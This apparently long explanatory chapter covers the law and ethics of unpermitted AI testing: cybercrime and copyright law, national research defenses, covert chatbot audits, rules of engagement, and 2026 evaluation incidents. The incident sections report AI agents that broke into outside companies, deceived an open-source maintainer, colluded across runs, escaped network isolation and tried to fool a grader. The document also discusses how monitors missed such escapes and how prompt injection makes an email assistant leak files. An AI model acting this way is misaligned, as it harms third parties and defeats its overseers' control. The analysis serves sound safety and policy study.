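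Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, also doubt that the Act helps AI companies much in enforcing their terms. They found that no developer had sued anyone for damages or an injunction for breaking those terms, though some had suspended accounts. OpenAI did accuse The New York Times of hacking, but only to defend itself.

The damage provision poses less of a problem for a tester who only gets a model to produce text. Courts generally don't count disclosing information as damage in itself, so extracting a model's hidden instructions is unlikely to qualify. The workshop report *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) noted that many attacks on AI may not need unauthorized access, which makes this provision the more likely fit for attacks that do harm a system. It would probably apply to a tester who floods a model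 with requests until it fails for everyone, or who gets an agent to delete a stranger's files.

The email assistant case differs because the tester never enters the stranger's account herself. She sends a message, and the stranger's own assistant opens the tax return and mails it to her. Albert and colleagues think this limits her liability under the access provision, since an innocent user's software does the accessing. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that cybercrime law doesn't cover such attacks. Relying on either view is risky, because another federal statute punishes anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves, and a jury may not care which program opened the file.

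| What the tester does | Access provision | Damage provision |
|---|---|---|
| Gets harmful text from a chatbot through her own account | Unsettled, but the better reading is no | Unlikely to apply |
| Does the same with a stolen password | Almost surely a crime | Unlikely to apply |
| Hides text in an email so that a stranger's assistant sends her a file | Unsettled and risky | Unlikely to apply to copying |
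| Hides text so that the assistant deletes the stranger's files | Unsettled and risky | Likely a crime |

### Breaking digital locks

Copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. A current exemption protects good-faith security research on software.

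In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters of AI research asked for another exemption to cover research into bias and other harmful output from AI systems. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote in support of protecting such research. The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed its advice. The office accepted that the research was valuable but found too little evidence that Section 1201 was the obstacle. Researchers were hindered mostly by companies' ability to suspend their accounts, which an exemption from copyright law would not remove.

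Researchers don't need an exemption to type prompts into a chatbot if doing so doesn't break a digital lock, so the refusal did them less harm than it might seem. They still lack clear protection when they have to break encryption to get at a model, for example to check whether one stored on a phone treats some users worse than others. The existing exemption might cover a search for security holes, but it doesn't clearly extend to tests for bias.

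The current exemptions last until October 2027, and the next round is due by then. Another request for an AI exemption would be stronger if it included examples of research that a technical lock prevented.

### Countries that wrote a defense into law

A few governments have gone further than a charging policy and written protection into criminal law, so courts must apply it whatever the prosecutor thinks.

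Since 2023, Belgium has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities in someone else's system without permission, as long as they have no intent to harm or defraud and do no more than they need to prove the vulnerability exists. They must send both the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center a short notice within 24 hours of the discovery and a full one within 72 hours. They may not publish their findings without the center's agreement.

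Portugal followed in December 2025 with an amendment to its cybercrime law. Researchers must aim solely to find vulnerabilities that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They may earn no more than their ordinary professional pay from the work. They must report what they find immediately to the owner and the national cybersecurity center, keep any data confidential, and delete it within ten days of the repair. The law excludes phishing, social engineering, password theft and attacks that overload a service.

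The UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no such defense, and security companies have campaigned for one for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at how to protect researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, if they follow certain safeguards.

Either of the two existing laws would let the tester with the email assistant do a fair amount. In Belgium, for example, she could show that hidden text makes the assistant forward a file, report it, and have a real defense if the vendor called the police. But lawmakers in both countries had ordinary software in mind, and an AI's tendency to give dangerous medical advice probably doesn't count as a vulnerability under either law. Portugal's defense also rules out phishing entirely, so nobody could use it for a live test of AI-written scams. In Belgium, anyone who wants to warn the public about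 a flaw needs an official's agreement first, which is a problem if the vendor is slow and the official is cautious.

### Why some people don't ask

The main reason for testing without permission is that an owner with something to hide can refuse, or can agree and then prepare for the test. For years, Volkswagen prepared for official emissions tests by installing software in its diesel cars that recognized when a test was running and cleaned up the exhaust only then. The deception was exposed after engineers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads and published their measurements in 2014. Volkswagen would have had good reason to refuse if the engineers had needed its approval.

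Tests for discrimination rely on the same principle. A landlord who knew which callers were testers would treat them all politely. For decades, American housing groups have sent Black and white testers to ask about the same apartment, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that a Black tester who was falsely told that nothing was available could sue. Researchers now run similar tests online. The ACLU's brief in *Van Buren* cited a study by Benjamin Edelman and colleagues (2017), who sent Airbnb hosts booking requests from invented guests. Hosts accepted guests with distinctively African American names about 16% less often than otherwise identical guests with white-sounding names.

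The Airbnb study used hosts who hadn't agreed to take part. Each spent a few minutes on a guest who did not exist, a real but small burden, close to what hosts put up with every week from guests who change their minds. An ethics board could reasonably find that risk minimal. It would be much harder to say the same of a study in which an account posing as a rape survivor argued with strangers on Reddit.

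### The NYU Ad Observatory

Facebook's dispute with researchers at New York University shows that an owner can stop a study without going to court. In 2020 Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and their colleagues released Ad Observer, a browser extension. Volunteers who installed it sent the team the political ads that Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Facebook's own public archive of political ads omitted most of the targeting information. Reporters also used the volunteers' data to find political ads that Facebook had failed to label.

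In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the team shut the project down, because its terms forbid automated data collection. The team carried on, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts, which also cut off their access to its official research tools.

Facebook said it was protecting privacy because the volunteers had agreed to share what they saw, but the extension also collected information about people who had not agreed. The researchers answered that those people were the advertisers, whose names appeared publicly on the ads. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and backed the researchers.

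Facebook's argument was sound in principle, because a volunteer can't consent for everyone who appears on her screen. But Facebook weakened it by also suggesting that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission had required it to act. Within two days, Facebook acknowledged that this was inaccurate, and Samuel Levine, a senior Commission official, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

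*Van Buren* had been decided two months earlier, but it made no difference because Facebook didn't need the CFAA to close an account. The episode is the best available evidence that owners sometimes refuse permission for self-interested reasons, though it doesn't prove that privacy was only a pretext.

### The covert chatbot tests of 2026

In two recent audits, testers posed as would-be attackers to find out what information chatbots would provide. The results would have had little value if the companies had known which accounts to watch.

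In the first, published in March 2026, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, working with CNN, posed as 13-year-old boys in the US and Ireland and asked ten chatbots for help with school shootings, synagogue bombings and other attacks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude consistently discouraged the supposed attackers, doing so in 76% of its responses.

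The other audit, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US congressional watchdog that investigated the Morris worm under an older name. In spring 2026, its staff tested the four most-used AI platforms, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They randomly gave each platform one of two scenarios, a car bomb meant to kill many people or an attack on the electrical grid. Each platform produced workable plans with specific targets in less than twelve hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the testers got past them each time with common techniques.

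Testing covertly allowed GAO to see how the safeguards treat a customer nobody has vouched for. A company that knew about the test might have exempted the account from suspension or assigned its best staff to monitor it. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and asked the experts which parts it could safely check. It reached its finding without any member of the public receiving a bomb threat or losing electricity.

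GAO's finding is narrow. Each platform got only one scenario, so the test can't rank them, and a success at some point in twelve hours of trying is weak evidence of how often an attempt would work. GAO acknowledges in its summary that the information wasn't new, but claims that the platforms assembled in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. To measure that difference properly, the office would have needed a second group of testers with a search engine and no chatbot.

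GAO also had advantages that most testers lack. A member of Congress had requested its work, so it was unlikely to be mistaken for a crime. A private citizen who spent twelve hours planning a car bomb with a chatbot, named a real hotel and then visited it would probably be suspected of planning an attack. The 2022 charging policy would help her only with charges under the CFAA.

### The case against going ahead anyway

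Critics of unpermitted testing can fairly reply that these examples make it look better than it is. Engineers measuring car exhaust and a federal watchdog are not typical of people who decide that the rules shouldn't apply to them. Vigilantes also act because they think the authorities are failing, and some are right, but they are still dangerous because nobody has checked their judgment and the people they hurt have no one to appeal to.

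The danger grows with the number of people who might act. Suppose a proposed live test would do more harm than good, and thirty people each have the means to run it. Each is sensible and has only a 5% chance of misjudging it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

When many people could each run a harmful test, one of them probably will, and it will be the person who misjudged it most. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. They suggested that people in this position should give weight to the fact that others have considered the same option and held back. The calculation assumes that people judge independently, which they don't if they talk to each other, and this is a reason for them to talk. Requiring every tester to get every company's consent creates the opposite problem, because one company can then block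 a test that everyone else considers worthwhile.

Another objection is that criminals can copy a method once it is demonstrated publicly. With AI, the method can stay useful for a long time, because vendors may be unable to fix the flaw and competitors' models often share it. An auditor can limit this risk. In the car bomb report, GAO identified the platforms only by letter in its results and redacted parts of the plans it reproduced. The drawback is that customers can't tell which product did what, and a company that expects anonymity has less to fear from failing. Secrecy matters little for techniques that are already common and much more for a new jailbreak that works on everything.

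The most common objection in court is that anyone who gets caught can claim to have been doing research. Uber's hackers ended up with paperwork that called their work research, Morris said his purpose was educational, and Auernheimer presented himself as a critic of AT&T's carelessness. The Justice Department's word "solely" makes the question one of motive, which an investigator can't observe directly. The Belgian and Portuguese conditions are easier to check because they depend on whether the person told the owner promptly, deleted the data and refrained from asking for money. Auernheimer would have failed on the first condition alone, because he went to a journalist instead of AT&T.

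Owners make self-serving claims as well. Facebook cited a settlement to justify actions the settlement didn't require, and a vendor whose product leaks tax returns may start citing its customers' privacy only when someone tests the product. Such claims are a reason to have someone other than the owner judge whether a test was acceptable, but people who defend unpermitted testing sometimes mistakenly treat them as a reason to let the tester judge.

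### Where the two sides agree

Hardly anyone objects to a test that uses only the tester's own accounts, devices and data. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* quotes a legal guide by Park and Albert, who write that research which "only accesses your own devices does not violate the CFAA". They say the same of resources on other people's devices that are public or for which the tester has valid credentials. The Justice Department draws a similar line. Its example of a case worth prosecuting is someone who has permission to use one email account and knowingly accesses other people's.

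Kilovaty would go further, arguing that a user can commit a crime by jailbreaking a model from her own account. He still wants prosecutors to focus on severe cases, such as people who generate working malicious code. Critics of unpermitted tests mostly worry about strangers' mail and money, which a tester who stays on the second rung of the ladder doesn't touch.

Much AI research fits within that limit. Both chatbot audits did, except for their use of false identities. The email test does too, if the tester attacks one of her own accounts from another. The vendor can still close both accounts, so she should save her evidence elsewhere before reporting the flaw.

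## Setting limits on a test and making them hold

A tester who plans to attack only her own accounts can still reach someone else's by mistake. An email assistant might send a tax return to an address it found in an old message, or she might mistype an address. How much harm such a mistake does depends on the limits she set beforehand.

Professional testers write these limits into a document called the rules of engagement, which they agree on with the system's owner before the test starts. NIST, the US standards agency, explained in its 2008 guide to security testing that the document lets a team carry out the listed activities without asking for permission each time. The team must make a new request before doing anything that isn't listed.

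### What to write down

For the email test, the rules might look like this:

| Item | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The email assistant | Test accounts 1 to 20, and no other address |
| Forbidden methods | Nothing harmful | No deleting, no messages to anyone outside the 20 accounts, no use of passwords found along the way |
| Time window | Next week | Monday to Friday, nine to five |
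| Stop conditions | If something goes wrong | Any message to an outside address, any real person's data, or 200 attempts |
| Contacts | The vendor's support line | Two named engineers who will answer during the test and can shut it down |
| Data handling | Treat data with care | Keep one redacted screenshot, delete the rest within seven days |

The list of targets needs the words "and no other address". Without them, it doesn't rule out testing other addresses. A human tester will usually stay within the list anyway, out of common sense and fear of prison, but an AI agent may not.

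Stop conditions should be numbers or events that leave little room for judgment, because the person running a test wants it to succeed and will be tempted to try once more. If the test runs unattended, it has to stop on its own. Morris had no way to recall his worm, but he could have made each copy delete itself after an hour, or check in regularly with a machine he controlled and quit if it got no answer.

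The contacts have to be awake when the test runs, and they need authority over everything it touches. Two testers in Iowa went to jail because their contacts, though awake, lacked that authority.

### The Iowa courthouse

In 2019 Iowa's Judicial Branch hired the security company Coalfire to test its defenses, including the physical security of its buildings. Shortly after midnight on September 11, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, got into the Dallas County courthouse, set off the alarm and waited for the police. They showed the responding deputies a letter of authorization, and the deputies were satisfied after phoning a state court official listed in it.

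Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. He said the courthouse belonged to the county and nobody had asked the county. He had both men arrested, and they spent about 20 hours in jail. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespassing, and dropped the case in January 2020. The two men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

The state could authorize an attack on its own computers and perhaps on its own offices, but it was much less clear that it could authorize a break-in at a building it did not own. The contract documents also conflicted about working at night, and state officials said afterwards that they had not intended anyone to force their way in. The settlement did not decide who was right. The men had acted openly and in good faith, but they spent more than six years in the dispute.

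A phone call to the county before the test would probably have prevented all this. The test could still have been a surprise if a single county official had kept it secret, just as one senior maintainer could have held a list of the test patches in the Linux case. A tester should ask whoever signs the letter to show that they control every target, and should delay the test if they can't.

### When the tester is an AI agent

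In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acknowledged that AI models had acted against outsiders during cybersecurity tests. The developers had approved the tests, but the outsiders had not agreed to them.

These tests measure how well a model can hack, so that its developer can decide what safeguards it needs. Many are "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a made-up network and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Evaluators switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because the filters would hide what the model can do. The limits on the agent then depend on the prohibitions in its prompt, the restrictions on its network and the people monitoring the test.

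### A scope that nobody stated

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two practice networks, in which seven models made 122 runs. AISI left the internet open so that agents could download tools. The prompt set no rules for behavior online and did not tell agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 runs.

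In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left offers of cooperation online, which agents in other runs found and used.

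The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of a file opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither knew about the test, but their caution kept it from doing damage. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

AISI had also given some agents the wrong instructions, which made the exercise look impossible to solve within its scope. That can't be the whole explanation, because some agents with correct instructions went out of bounds too. After reading the published prompt, Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them. One of his readers pointed to a line that told agents not to give up if their first approach failed. A person hired under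 the same instructions would still have known not to con a stranger, but AISI had relied on the models' training to teach them that.

### A false statement in the prompt

Anthropic's prompts stated the limits of the test incorrectly. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. The prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests.

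The false statement may have done more damage than saying nothing, because it gave the models a reason to treat every real system they found as part of the test. In four of the six runs, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company, so it attacked the real one and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

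CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reported that Irregular normally checks that the companies it invents don't already exist. Its instructions also gave the target's name and internal addresses, so the agents knew where the target was supposed to be. But Anthropic had set no limit on where else they could look.

The same supplier's mistakes affected other developers. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a Meta model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into another company and changed its internal systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also attacked outsiders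 during Irregular's tests, separately from the better-known attack on Hugging Face. Google later confirmed three such break-ins from May. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the model ended each intrusion after determining that the company was real.

A developer that hires an evaluator still chooses to hand over a model without its usual filters. Two days after Meta's disclosure, US Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg with concerns about, among other things, how Meta decides to reduce a model's safeguards for a test. Someone at the developer has to be responsible for that decision, and should check the network or send someone to check it. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping a test offline is a matter of "basic control measures".

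### A barrier that agents got through

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes tests in July in which most agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. But they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents turned the server into a message board, then exploited a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet.

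Two researchers from the evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents wanted to learn how the automated grader worked so they could fool it. They recognized the attack was out of scope, and their written reasoning shows that they joined because they expected it to help the group.

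The attack did not even help the agents cheat. They had already worked out the flags but believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained them. According to OpenAI, its version of the grader made no such check.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have had no solution. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that can't succeed within the rules, and has no accepted way to give up, has a strong reason to look for ways around them.

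METR's account is the best independent evidence about any of these incidents, but it covers the agents' behavior and not whether OpenAI's safeguards or response were adequate. There were also so many records that the researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication, although METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from cases it noted.

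### Monitoring that came too late

OpenAI had a chance to stop its agents two weeks before the attack. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked the server out. Staff took it offline, blocked the flaws they had found and removed the agents' stolen access. Testing resumed on July 7.

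A day later, agents had built a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

The on-call staff had to judge how serious the alert was without knowing what would follow. A written stop condition would have spared them that judgment. If the rules had required the run to end after any contact between agents meant to be isolated, it would have ended with the June alert.

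AISI's staff reacted faster once they knew. A general security alert on July 28 flagged data leaving a test machine, and staff shut down every run within an hour. But no system was monitoring the evaluation itself, so agents had already been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

Anthropic found its incidents by reading records, some of them months old. Its first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic (2026) disclosed in September. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything, so neither would have alerted it.

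### Why the rates cannot be compared

It is tempting to turn these reports into a league table. The raw figures differ enormously:

| Search | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 10 runs with an unsanctioned action online | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic, July | 6 runs that broke into an outside organization | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,501 |
| Anthropic, September | 7 runs that did so | 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

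The last two rows describe the same company and nearly the same incidents. The rate fell about 3,000-fold because Anthropic widened its search to include training records and many tests unrelated to hacking. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence of what a model does when it has a hacking task and an open connection, as models did in all of AISI's runs.

The two organizations also counted different things. AISI counted attempts, the most serious of which failed, while Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into someone's systems. AISI's worst case, the attempt to plant code in an open-source project, would not have counted under Anthropic's standard.

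Even within AISI's figures, the models are hard to rank. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of bounds, compared with one of the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 by the other five models. But some agents used accounts and messages that an earlier agent had left online, so the nine runs weren't independent. The problem is worse at OpenAI, where agents recruited each other, so 700 agents joining one attack are closer to a single event than to 700 separate ones.

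California's lawyers say OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number can't be compared with other figures unless we know how many tests OpenAI ran and what counted as losing control.

### Why a model's own judgment is a weak limit

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model had stopped by itself. It was the newest of the three models involved, which was consistent with the idea that behavior improves as models improve.

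By September Anthropic had tested that idea by restarting the model from various points in the record to see what else it might have done. The model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so the company concluded that the stop may have been luck.

Mythos 5 was more worrying. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the malicious software would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then convinced itself that everything was simulated. When researchers edited the record to make the simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but continued. It stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation, that the models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated, and described the problem as biased reasoning combined with recklessness.

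This revision matters to anyone who writes a prompt because it implies that replacing the false statement with a true one would not have been a complete fix. Instructions help some models. When researchers gave Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. But in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

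Much lower rates would still be too high, because evaluators repeat their tests so often. Suppose an agent goes out of bounds in one run in a thousand, and the evaluator makes 10,000 runs. The chance that all of them stay within the rules is

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005

or about one in 22,000. For a 99% chance of a clean series, the risk per run has to be about one in a million. Confirming a rate that low is hardly practical. If *n* independent runs produce no incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence, so the evaluator would need some three million clean runs. Checking that a cable is unplugged takes a minute.

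### What the evaluators use instead

The evaluators now enforce limits mostly through the equipment around the model rather than through the model itself. Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for every partner that tests its unreleased models without the usual hacking filters. Anthropic asks these partners to keep the models offline by default and to verify this before each evaluation. Before the real test begins, partners also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.

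Its new rules for prompts, which are simple to copy, require each prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries as instructions. If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and may mislead the model about everything else.

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is building controls that limit agents to certain parts of the network. AISI and Anthropic have also introduced monitoring that can block an action while the test is running. Anthropic tested its new live monitors on the recorded incidents and found that they reliably caught this behavior. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets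 as simulated.

That failure shows how two safeguards can protect no better than one. If a barrier fails in one series of tests in 100, and a monitor misses one escape in 20, both should fail together once in 2,000 series, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. A monitor that relies on what the agent writes will tend to fail when the agent has convinced itself of something false. Records of actions aren't fully reliable either, since METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained faked records of what an agent had done, all of them apparently small tests. A monitor should therefore also watch network traffic from outside the agent's machine, where the agent can't easily change the record.

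Tighter limits can make a test less realistic. In comments that CyberScoop quoted, Irregular argued that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a test without it may understate what a model could do for a criminal. OpenAI had roughly limited its agents to an approved store of tools, and they got out through the store. An evaluator who wants realism may have to build a copy of the relevant parts of the internet, which is expensive and will never be complete.

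Another new rule is that evaluators should confirm an exercise has a solution before giving it to an agent. That isn't always possible, because the most informative tests are often ones nobody has solved. In those cases, the agent needs an accepted way to stop and report failure. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the January incident broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

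### Whether an accident can count as a demonstration

AISI described its incident partly as a success. It wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and that finding it in a controlled evaluation was better than finding it after more capable models had spread. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

AISI's view has considerable merit. Its staff had never seen an agent target real people with this kind of deception. They published a detailed report, including the prompt, which let outsiders such as Schneier disagree with them. Other evaluators have since changed their rules, which will probably prevent worse incidents.

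Critics question whether AISI had the right to run its tests this way. A reader of Schneier's blog called them deliberate cyberattacks because the evaluators knew that models without filters were prone to misbehave. The reader is partly right, because AISI chose to put unfiltered models online. But "deliberate" goes too far, since AISI did not expect its agents to target real people. The incidents are unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful products, a possibility that some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Google didn't disclose its incidents until a newspaper asked, and Anthropic's second report made its models look worse than the first had.

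The word "controlled" is the weak point in AISI's defense. By its own account, AISI gave the agents open internet access, did not tell them how to behave online and did not monitor the runs live. It controlled the agents' access to its own systems much better than their access to other people's.

A contained test could also have revealed much of this. Anthropic later reproduced the Mythos 5 behavior in a simulation, without putting anyone outside at risk. In that simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave differently in a real setting. But the live incidents leave a similar doubt, because AISI still can't say when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

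The incidents were not legitimate demonstrations, though they are useful to learn from, as a plane crash is to engineers. Nobody considered whether exposing the maintainer was necessary, asked his permission, or decided how far to go, so there was no decision to defend. The Cornell commission took the same view of the benefits of Morris's worm. An evaluator can fairly claim credit only for its conduct before and after the accident, and how we judge its conduct beforehand depends largely on how much it should have expected.

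### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

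Bonta relies on public nuisance, a doctrine aimed at activities that endanger or disturb a community, and on California's unfair competition law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act fits the case badly, because no person at OpenAI seems to have meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. Public nuisance lets him ask a judge to stop a dangerous activity without proving that anyone intended the harm. Under the unfair competition law, he alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring. A company that publishes its limits can therefore face legal claims for failing to keep them, as well as for the damage.

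Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

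His reply may help OpenAI less than it seems to. If every lab has the problem, Bonta may have been unfair to single out OpenAI, but a widely known danger is also easier to foresee. However, most of the other incidents came to light only after the Hugging Face attack, so they aren't evidence of what OpenAI should have known in early July.

OpenAI's records are better evidence for the state. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses the company's technical report to describe several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules, and the June alert followed a month later. OpenAI answers that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand what the messages between agents meant. It can also say that it fixed the flaws it knew about and that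 the agents then escaped through a new one. That is a fair defense against the charge that it should have known about the new flaw, but a weaker one against the charge that it should have expected agents that had escaped once to try again.

Public nuisance may be the harder claim to prove, because California law requires harm to a community or a considerable number of people, and the main victim was one company. Bonta therefore stresses the continuing danger to anyone with a computer on the internet and lists other incidents, including an attack on foreign government databases that held health information. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

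### The European research exemption

In Europe, the dispute is about whether the law covers such tests at all. The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't apply here. But the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data.

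The companies can argue that they planned simulations and that an accident doesn't turn a simulation into a live test. The definition gives them some support because it refers to a test's purpose. The Commission can answer that agents that spent days inside another company's systems were operating in the real world, whatever the plan. If the companies are right, the law would be stricter with an evaluator who openly plans a careful live test than with one who runs a poorly contained laboratory test. The companies' argument would also be weaker for any model already on sale during the test.

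The companies may also have a defense based on timing, because the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

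## Telling the vendor, the people affected and the public

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all published reports on what their agents did to outsiders in 2026. But anyone who demonstrates an AI harm, on purpose or by accident, also has to tell the vendor, who may be able to fix the flaw, and the people affected. These duties are separate, though people can easily assume that a report to the vendor, or a blog post, covers everyone.

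In the email assistant case, the vendor, the people affected and the public need different information. The vendor's engineers need the exact hidden text so that they can repeat the attack. A customer whose tax return went to a stranger needs to know who has it, whether they have deleted it, and what she should do now. The public needs to know that the assistant can leak files, so that people can decide whether to let it read their email.

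The tester should tell the vendor and the customer immediately. The customer shouldn't have to wait for a fix, since her tax return has already leaked. The tester may have to wait before telling the public, because criminals would also read the announcement. Security researchers have detailed rules for telling vendors and the public, but they have thought less about telling the people affected, because a researcher who tests software on their own machine affects nobody else.

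### How coordinated disclosure works

In her private report, the tester tells the vendor when she intends to publish. The vendor acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and works on a fix. She publishes on that date, or earlier if the vendor has released a fix.

If the vendor doesn't reply, she can warn it and then publish, or ask a coordinator for help. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case, and then try to reach the vendor. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, they normally publish 45 days after the initial report, even if no fix exists. They tell the vendor beforehand and post its response if it disagrees.

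Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given vendors longer. From 2021, its *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the fix before the team published the flaw. If a vendor fixed a flaw on day 47, for example, publication was due on day 77. The team dropped the extra 30 days on November 13, 2026. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the wait only created a false sense of secrecy.

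Three days later, Anthropic announced shorter disclosure deadlines for the flaws it finds in other organizations' software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that a 90-day deadline made sense when a flaw could stay private for months, but that when one AI model finds a flaw, another is now increasingly likely to find it too.

| Who publishes | Deadline in late 2026 | Announced changes | If attackers already use the flaw |
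|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | None | Probably sooner |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | 7 days |
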